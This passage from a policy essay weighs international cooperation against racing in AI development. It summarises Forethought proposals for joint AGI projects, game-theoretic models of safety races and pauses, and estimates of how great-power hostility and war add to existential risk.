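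In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests a possible bargain in which China lets the United States alone build superintelligence in return for credible commitments to share power and benefits and to protect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that America would do better with 80% of a very large pie than with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Such a bargain could prevent a catastrophic race, but it could also protect the Chinese Communist Party from outside pressure for as long as the commitments lasted, and leave smaller countries dependent on what the two powers chose to give them.

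Enforcement could increase governments' power at home as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Inspectors can watch large data centres without watching many people, but restrictions on research are more intrusive because officials need to know what individual scientists are working on. A government could turn those powers against its critics. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance can also expose terrorists and people plotting a coup, so its effects depend heavily on who controls it.

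A government monopoly on advanced AI creates another danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that centralisation could give a few officials exclusive access to systems that would help them seize power. An agreement increases this danger if it reserves such systems for governments, but reduces it if it stops everyone from building them.

Agreements with repressive governments don't always strengthen them. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western countries accepted that Europe's borders were inviolable, as the Soviet government wanted. It also accepted commitments on human rights, which dissidents then used to challenge it. This is one case, but it suggests that an agreement's terms can matter as much as who signs it.

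### What joint projects could speed up

Even without leading to a world government, cooperation can do harm if it helps people build something dangerous sooner. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project, led by the United States and other democracies, that would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but would "gladly trade" that for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start it.

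The trade is bad if the project gains the extra speed but never uses the control. MacAskill estimates elsewhere that merging companies' existing computing power could quickly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. If a project pooled this power and then had to race outsiders, it could leave everyone with less time than before.

Having more partners could also make a project less secure. If one member let a thief copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, the other members' precautions would do little to protect them. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders, though he says this may not be technically feasible. Another paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends that such projects limit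 only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is also unsure whether developers could separate the two kinds.

These dangers are greatest for joint development, and a joint US-China laboratory would add the problem of sharing secrets with a rival. They are smaller for shared safety research, though some safety methods also make AI more capable. Mutual limits have the opposite effect because they slow development.

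### A race can also end with one ruler

Caplan's argument favours a world of many independent countries, but a race to build AGI might not preserve one. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if only one country ran it. The project's leaders would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI improved rapidly into superintelligence, the leaders might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far one project can keep the improvements to itself.

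Caplan considered this possibility in 2008, after Bostrom had suggested it, and found it highly implausible. He thought modern communications would prevent the first country to make a breakthrough from monopolising it for long enough to dominate the others. The short gap between American and Chinese AI supports his view so far. But if progress becomes much faster, a lead of even a few months could be long enough.

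Anyone worried about tyranny therefore has to compare the risk that cooperation produces a permanent ruler with the risk that a race does. MacAskill and Hadshar think several governments should share control of the first AGI project, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. They prefer a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country. If the coalition represented 500 million people, it would give a say to 500 million times as many people as a single ruler would, and expanding it to all 8 billion would multiply that number by only 16. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

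Excluding countries also carries risks. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the prospect of a world government could lead outsiders to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the project. They would offer those countries large benefits and credible guarantees of sovereignty, but would give authoritarian ones little formal power.

MacAskill's proposal shows how the members might divide power. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Only half of the data centres would be in America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them all down. But these safeguards would have to restrain the strongest member just when it had the most to gain by breaking them.

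Agreements can also expire, and MacAskill wants any major new institution to lapse unless its members renew it. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Expiry would help keep options open, provided that whoever controlled the AI in the meantime could not dictate the next agreement.

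### Whether lasting institutions need a war

Another worry is that peace could prevent strong international institutions from forming. The Congress of Vienna followed the Napoleonic Wars, and the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. If governments accept such institutions only after a disaster, peace now might lead to weaker cooperation later.

This is a poor argument against peace, because Van der Merwe and Hadshar's history of the UN Charter includes several institutions and agreements from peacetime. The International Committee of the Red Cross dates from the 1860s, and 26 countries, including all the major powers, attended the first Hague conference on the laws of war in 1899. Intelsat began in 1964, and *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), also from Forethought, treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a strategically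 important technology.

None of these could force a great power to obey, but neither could the institutions that followed wars. The League of Nations failed to stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, little more than a year after the deadliest war in history. The United Nations was supposed to have substantial military forces, but the committee responsible for them had effectively stopped working by 1948.

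A war between nuclear powers might also leave nobody able to build anything better. If one side won, it would probably write the rules, much as the United States and Britain wrote most of the UN Charter. People who fear concentrated power should therefore not want a new order to begin with such a war.

### Survival and the quality of the future

The form of cooperation most likely to ensure humanity's survival may not lead to the best future. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, argues that a single government would reduce most of the large existential risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable worldwide tyranny would itself be one. An agreement can therefore reduce some existential risks while increasing others.

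A simple calculation shows how this affects how much cooperation someone should want. Quality here runs from 0, for a future no better than extinction, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. The expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the average quality of the futures in which people survive. The figures below are invented.

| Degree of cooperation | Chance of survival | Average quality | Expected value |
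|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 80% | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Accident warnings | 81% | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| Verified limits on the most dangerous AI | 90% | 0.48 | 0.432 |
| World government | 95% | 0.40 | 0.380 |

Someone who looked only at survival would choose the world government. If the quality of the future also counts, the verified limits are the best option and the world government is worse than no agreement. Caplan thinks an eternal tyranny might be worse than extinction. If so, some futures would score below zero, and the case against the world government would be stronger.

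MacAskill has argued, according to a summary of his *Better Futures* essays, that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring survival. He also thinks human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty for good. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region even if all life on Earth died out. If these replacement civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. These figures are highly speculative, and many people will care about humanity's survival whatever might replace it.

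The best degree of cooperation also depends on how dangerous the world is without an agreement. Suppose the chance of survival were only 40% with no agreement, 60% with verified limits and 95% under a world government, with the same average qualities as before. The expected values would be 0.20, 0.29 and 0.38, so the world government would be best. People who fear tyranny equally can therefore differ on how much cooperation to accept because they disagree about how likely humanity is to survive a race.

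## How much racing raises the danger

How much an agreement is worth depends partly on how dangerous a race would be without it. Game theorists have modeled when rivals neglect safety, and their conclusions depend on a few assumptions about who wins, how bad losing is and what the rivals know about each other.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later papers extend or criticise. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

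A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so it gains *εes*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

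*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or full safety if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, just as it would if both took full precautions. The race has halved their average payoff, from 0.5 to 0.25, and given neither an advantage. But neither team can do better by becoming more careful alone.

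The formulas for other cases, again with *μ* = 1, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility makes every case safer. Going from two teams to five makes every case in the table more dangerous, which is a reason to merge projects. But more teams can reduce the danger when *μ* is large and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

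Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the next team divided by *e*, the level of hostility between teams. At maximum hostility (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

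These percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because, in the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and, with *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. If *μ* is 4, skill matters much more than risk-taking, and the three figures for two hostile teams fall from 50%, 67% and 67% to 0%, 8% and 23%. Nobody has measured *μ* for AI. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines it, so governments can do little to change it.

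### Races that a small lead does not decide

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, but luck also matters in real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a similar model of two states. They added a quantity *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

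1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If *m* is 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. If *m* is 10, it wins 73% of the time, and if *m* is very large, it nearly always wins.

Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. It also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In an example with high hostility, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies mainly when a small advantage greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

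Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and to rise as scientists learn what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and the project had become a secret race.

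The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of not knowing a rival's strength. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But ignorance can explain only part of the build-up, because the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965.

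Knowledge had the opposite effect in the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. In response, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

They also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. They found that a democracy racing an autocracy that cares less about disasters will be less careful than it would be against another democracy. Relying on a responsible leader is therefore a problem, since a careless rival can make that leader less responsible.

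### When a mutual pause is stable

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is at worst no worse than a rival's hated success at maximum hostility. Roussel and colleagues let it be much worse. In their model, two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
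- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- The cost of loss of control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe is for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A catastrophe therefore has a payoff of −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about how superintelligence can be built, or whether it can be. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability helps.

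Safety, *s*, is 1 if a state pauses and 0.85 if it races, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone were often around 5%.

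Consider two equal rivals (*Δ* = 0) with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but runs a 15% risk when it does, so its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is at least as good once *C* reaches 1.59. For equal rivals in general, a mutual pause is stable if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (2(1 − *s*))] × [1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)] − 1

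If *W* falls to 0.7, so that second place is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the required *C* falls to 0.81. A government that expects losing to be tolerable needs only about half as much fear of catastrophe to keep to a mutual pause as one that expects to lose everything.

When *W* is 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0. A *C* of 1.59 then means that the gap between a rival's victory and catastrophe is about one and a half times the gap between a rival's victory and one's own. Someone who thinks of catastrophe as human extinction might easily accept that, but a leader who thinks domination by a rival is nearly as bad as extinction would not.

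Even if a mutual pause is stable, the two states may fail to reach it. A state that expects its equal to race will pause only if *C* is at least

[*sW* / (2(1 − *s*))] × [exp((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1] − 1

which is 8.86 with *W* = 1 and 5.91 with *W* = 0.7. Roussel and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes:

- **Safe harmony:** both states pause, whatever each expects the other to do. For equal rivals with *W* = 1, this requires *C* to be above 8.86.
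- **Trust:** the two states are in a trust dilemma, so each does what it expects the other to do. For the same rivals, *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe. For the same rivals, *C* is below 1.59.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. This requires a gap between them.

The range for trust is wide, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view that the contest can be a trust dilemma, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. With *σ* at 0.1 and a 15% risk from racing, a mutual pause between equals with *W* = 1 requires a *C* of 1.59. Raising *σ* to 0.2 lowers the required *C* to 0.76, because neither side can be confident that racing will bring victory. If *σ* stays at 0.1, the required *C* is 2.93 at a 5% risk and 0.58 at a 30% risk.

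The effect of a lead is less obvious. Setting *C* = 2, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Lead (*Δ*) | Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Trust: both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | 73% | Preemption: both race | 15% |
| 0.3 | 95% | Subversion: leader pauses, laggard races | 3% |

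A small lead can be worse than none, although Roussel and colleagues associate preemption with rivals that are nearly level. At a lead of 0.1, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses, so it won't hold back. Pausing would then cut the leader's chance from 73% to 38%, so the leader races too. At a lead of 0.3, the leader can pause and still win 82% of the time, so the laggard's racing is dangerous only in the other 18% of cases.

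This supports the argument that a long lead lets a careful country slow down. It also means that a country starting roughly level with its rivals may pass through a more dangerous period before it gains a long lead. But models give different results about leads. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, implies that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high.

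The word "pause" is also misleading here, because in Roussel and colleagues' formulas one of two pausing states still wins, so pausing works like slow development with perfect safety. A real moratorium would keep both states from getting superintelligence while it lasted, and each would have to value the existing situation enough to give up its chance of winning. The thresholds above therefore apply better to a careful slowdown than to a long ban.

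Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear loss of control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but most of it is about whether a catastrophe is likely or deserves attention. The model also depends on how bad leaders in Washington and Beijing think a catastrophe would be compared with losing to each other, and polls of the American public are weak evidence of that.

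### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

A larger *C* makes restraint more attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared disaster may make no difference. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster and *I* the cost of deploying it. The country that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

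First: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both countries suffer the disaster, so *D* appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them. The country therefore prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. Tan calls the range in which countries deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger *D* widens this region because it lowers the expected payoff of deploying without making either country less willing to deploy.

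Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's game, one country is about to deploy a system as dangerous as its rival's, so the rival can only choose whether to go first or second. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely. American restraint accomplishes little if China will deploy an equally dangerous system next month, but it could accomplish a great deal if China also waits or uses the time to make its system safer.

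This is a reason to seek an agreement early. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies how countries choose whether to start a race. Tan contrasts this choice with the end of a race, and says that cooperation at the start can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Under Tan's formula, sharing the benefits could also remedy a race that has already begun. Suppose *I* is 1 and *π* is one half. If the second country gets nothing, the first will deploy once *V* exceeds 2. If the second gets 40% of the benefits, *V* must exceed 10. As the shares approach equality, the required value rises without limit, because the extra gain from going first shrinks toward zero. The promise to share must be believable, though, and the winner might be strong enough to break it.

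If each country thinks it is more careful than its rival, the risk of disaster does not cancel out when it compares going first with letting its rival go first. A government that expects its own system to be safe with probability 90%, and its rival's with probability 80%, has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of *D*, the harm from a disaster. The more it fears disaster, the more it therefore hurries. Both governments hurry if each believes it is the more careful one, even though at least one of them is wrong.

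Companies may face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

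### Rivals that can respond

In the models so far, each side chooses once, but in a real race each can watch the other for months or years and change its speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when this lets rivals restrain each other without a government to enforce the arrangement. They modeled companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

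Two companies choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, somewhere between the two. There is no risk as long as the leading company's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time, at a rate *λ*. Each step in a company's own capability raises its profits by a proportion *α*, and each step by its rival lowers them by *β*. In the simplest version, where *λ* is constant, there are three possibilities:

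- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race.
- If *λ* is above that but below (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is stable and perpetual racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth when both companies race instead of keeping pace. If the risk is smaller than this, both prefer the race. The upper limit is the growth that a company gives up by slowing down alone. Between the limits, the companies face another trust dilemma. The gap between the limits is (1 − *g*)*β*, so this middle case exists only because each company's progress hurts the other.

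With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. With faster safety research (*g* = 0.9), they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes AI safer and restraint easier, because a company that waits for it gives up less speed. Technical safety work and cooperation can help each other, although people often compare them as alternatives. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits as a cost of disaster. They note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the harm to society.

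The threat of a future race can keep companies to the arrangement, but each must notice when its rival breaks away. If progress stays hidden for *L* months, a company that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. If restraint means half speed (*g* = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. In the middle case, restraint can fail if the delay is too long, but when the risk is high enough, it can last despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the delay.

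Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. Two states do research in rounds. Each discovery is useful and may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its older discoveries. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to what they would do without it, which is often to race.

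This bargain works only under certain conditions. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep it if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three ahead, it stops sharing because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, no gap worked, because the leader was no longer worried enough to share. A larger penalty for losing can therefore help cooperation, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a larger advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause harder.

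Sharing technology with the laggard sometimes keeps it out of the race when paying it would not. If the leader pays money, its lead keeps growing until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap stays the same and the laggard can still threaten to race.

The bargain prevents the laggard's accidents and may give the leader more time to reflect, but the leader can still build the breakthrough technology and could lose control of a superintelligence. China would also have to accept coming second, and Goldstein and Salib doubt it would do so permanently. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

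### What rivals should reveal

The models seem to give contradictory advice about transparency, partly because they are about different kinds of information:

| Model | What rivals learn | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capability | More dangerous than complete ignorance; can be safer than knowing only one's own capability if hostility is moderate |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capability | Safer than knowing only one's own capability, unless a small lead is likely to decide the race |
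| Fudenberg and Koh | Whether a rival has secretly sped up | Makes restraint easier in the middle range of risk |
| Stafford and Trager | Whether a rival is keeping a bargain | Helps, though some bargains survive without it |

Roussel and colleagues did not model uncertainty about who is ahead, but they suspect that more of it would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

In the models where each side chooses once, neither can punish the other for breaking a promise, so information can't help enforce promises and can only change how hard each side competes. Stafford and Trager add that information is especially harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other and a tiny advantage guarantees victory. They thought this described AI poorly in 2022, when nobody knew which steps would lead to a transformative system.

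A treaty that made the United States and China reveal their best systems, but didn't limit what they did next, could therefore make a close race more dangerous, because each might discover that skipping a few weeks of safety testing would put it ahead. If the treaty also set limits, the disclosures would let each side check that the other was complying. Inspectors might reduce the danger further by reporting only whether a project was within the limits, not how it compared with its rival.

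Complete ignorance about who is ahead is the safest condition in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, but it isn't a realistic policy for AI because released systems already show roughly who is ahead. Secrecy about unreleased systems could prevent a sprint between close rivals, but it could also cause one if a government wrongly believes it is far behind, as the United States did in the 1950s.

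Emery-Xu and colleagues favoured openness while progress was uncertain, and warned against exaggerated claims that human-level AI was near. They cited a survey in which experts gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060, but many forecasts now give much earlier dates. If the steps to superintelligence are becoming clearer, decisiveness may be rising, and unlimited openness may be riskier than it was when they wrote.

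### Assumed risks and divided governments

We cannot use the models to measure how much existential risk a US-China race adds, because the modelers choose the most important numbers. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing brings none, so moving from a mutual race to a mutual pause reduces the risk by 15 percentage points. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, the same agreement would reduce the risk by only five points, even if both governments kept it perfectly.

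The models are more useful for testing arguments. Someone who says that self-interest always forces countries to race has to explain why *C* is below Roussel and colleagues' threshold. To argue instead that the threat of extinction is bound to restrain countries, one has to answer Tan by showing that one country's restraint would make the disaster less likely.

All of this treats each state or company as a single player with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also competes in elections every four years and may sacrifice the country's long-term interests to win them. A leader can enjoy the prestige of winning a race while the whole population shares the risk. The effective *W* may then be higher, or *C* lower, than for the country's citizens.

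Governments may not control the companies that are racing, either. A model with two teams may be a reasonable approximation if the United States and China each direct their developers closely, but the rows for five teams in the table above are closer if several companies make their own decisions. At maximum hostility and with no knowledge of capability, going from two teams to five raises the calculated chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

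In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have been developing since 2019, people play government leaders and company executives as AI advances. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies generally ended up racing each other, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The players knew that no real disaster could follow, which may have made them bolder. But if real companies behave the same way, a government could sincerely promise restraint to its rival without knowing that its own companies were breaking the promise.

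## How much hostility and war add to existential risk

The race models leave out many of the ways hostile powers could ruin the future, including a war over territory. A few researchers have instead tried to estimate the total risk from hostility between powers. The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which borrows a method from public health, where researchers ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asks readers to estimate the existential risk over the next hundred years, and then how much of it would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other.

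Ord estimated that the prospect of great-power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk. He put the total risk at about one in six, so war's share is roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than he assigned to most of the specific dangers in his book. His main reason was that he thought the threat of such a war had driven most of the existential risk of the twentieth century. He offered no model and said that precision was impossible. He was more confident that great-power war adds more risk than asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural dangers combined.

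The tenth and the one in six are separate judgements, so someone who accepts the tenth but puts the total risk at 3% would get only 0.3 percentage points. Cooperation could also reduce risk by more than Ord's figure, because two countries that were certain never to fight might still race to build AI for money or prestige.

### Clare's three routes

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to break the risk into parts. He described three routes from tension between great powers to an existential catastrophe:

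- Tension makes other dangers worse, even without a war. Governments cooperate less and develop dangerous technologies faster.
- A war destroys civilisation directly, with nuclear weapons or with something worse that nobody has invented yet.
- Humanity survives a war but then succumbs to another danger, such as a pandemic that a weakened world cannot handle or a victorious regime that makes its rule permanent.

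The Cold War shows how the first route works. The superpowers never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. Clare also thought tension could reduce risk, because rivals may develop defences sooner and a divided world may try several policies instead of making one mistake everywhere. He was too unsure of the net effect to include this route in his total, even though it is the route that technology cooperation would affect most directly.

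He put the rest at 1 to 2% before 2100, nearly all of it from future weapons. He thought it more likely than not that someone would develop transformative new weapons. He put the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release them at 30 to 70% if a great-power war occurred and 5 to 30% if it didn't. If they were used or released, he put the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe at 0.5 to 25% with a war and 0.1 to 15% without one.

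Some numbers from within those ranges show how the chain works. Suppose the chance of war is 45% and the chance of new weapons is 60%. With a war, the chance of deployment is 50% and the chance that deployment is catastrophic is 5%. Without a war, these are 20% and 3%. The total risk is then

0.45 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.87%

If the great powers were certain not to fight, the risk would fall from 0.87% to 0.36%. Some risk would remain because accidents could still happen in peacetime.

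Clare put the chance of the third route, permanent tyranny, at about one in 10,000 even if a war occurred. He multiplied a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world by a 1% chance that its rule would be unbreakable. Several academics he consulted disliked the whole model because it left out smaller states and feedback, such as new weapons making rivals more afraid of each other.

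Clare changed the third route in *Great power conflict*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career. In this version, a war can alter the long-term future by changing which countries and institutions dominate afterwards. The change could be good or bad. Fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries before the Second World War, and a wave of democratisation followed it.

### Whether war is in decline

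These estimates depend on the chance of war. Great powers have fought about two wars per century over the past 500 years, which is roughly a 2% chance each year. If that rate still holds, there is an 80% chance of at least one in the next 80 years. But none has happened since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers disagree about whether this is a lasting change or luck.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that war has declined lastingly. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) reports that Western European countries started about two new wars a year for 600 years and have started none since 1945. Worldwide, the yearly death rate in war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to less than 1 in the twenty-first century. Pinker credits democracy, trade, international organisations and changing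 moral attitudes. He thinks circumstances now trigger violent impulses less often, not that human nature has become peaceful. He accepts that "only time will tell" whether the decline will last.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in reply to Pinker. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. He thinks that international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon, explain changes in the amount of war better than general human progress does. That is mildly encouraging for cooperation, although he added that nobody knows how to design an order that maximizes peace.

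Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which has grown so much that the rate nearly always falls. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that this treats every person on Earth as equally likely to add to any war, as if a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. He instead counted wars and battle deaths, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years afterwards.

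Clauset then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If the risk is constant, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century. He calculated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be good statistical evidence that the risk had changed.

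Other studies disagree about whether war has declined. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, cites work by Cirillo and Taleb to argue that a few peaceful decades are not statistically meaningful. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an open textbook, finds recent decades about as warlike as the historical average. By contrast, *The Waning of War is Real* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2013) concludes that data errors could explain the fall in battle deaths since 1945 only under very strong assumptions. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that found a possible break in the pattern of war around 1950 or 1965.

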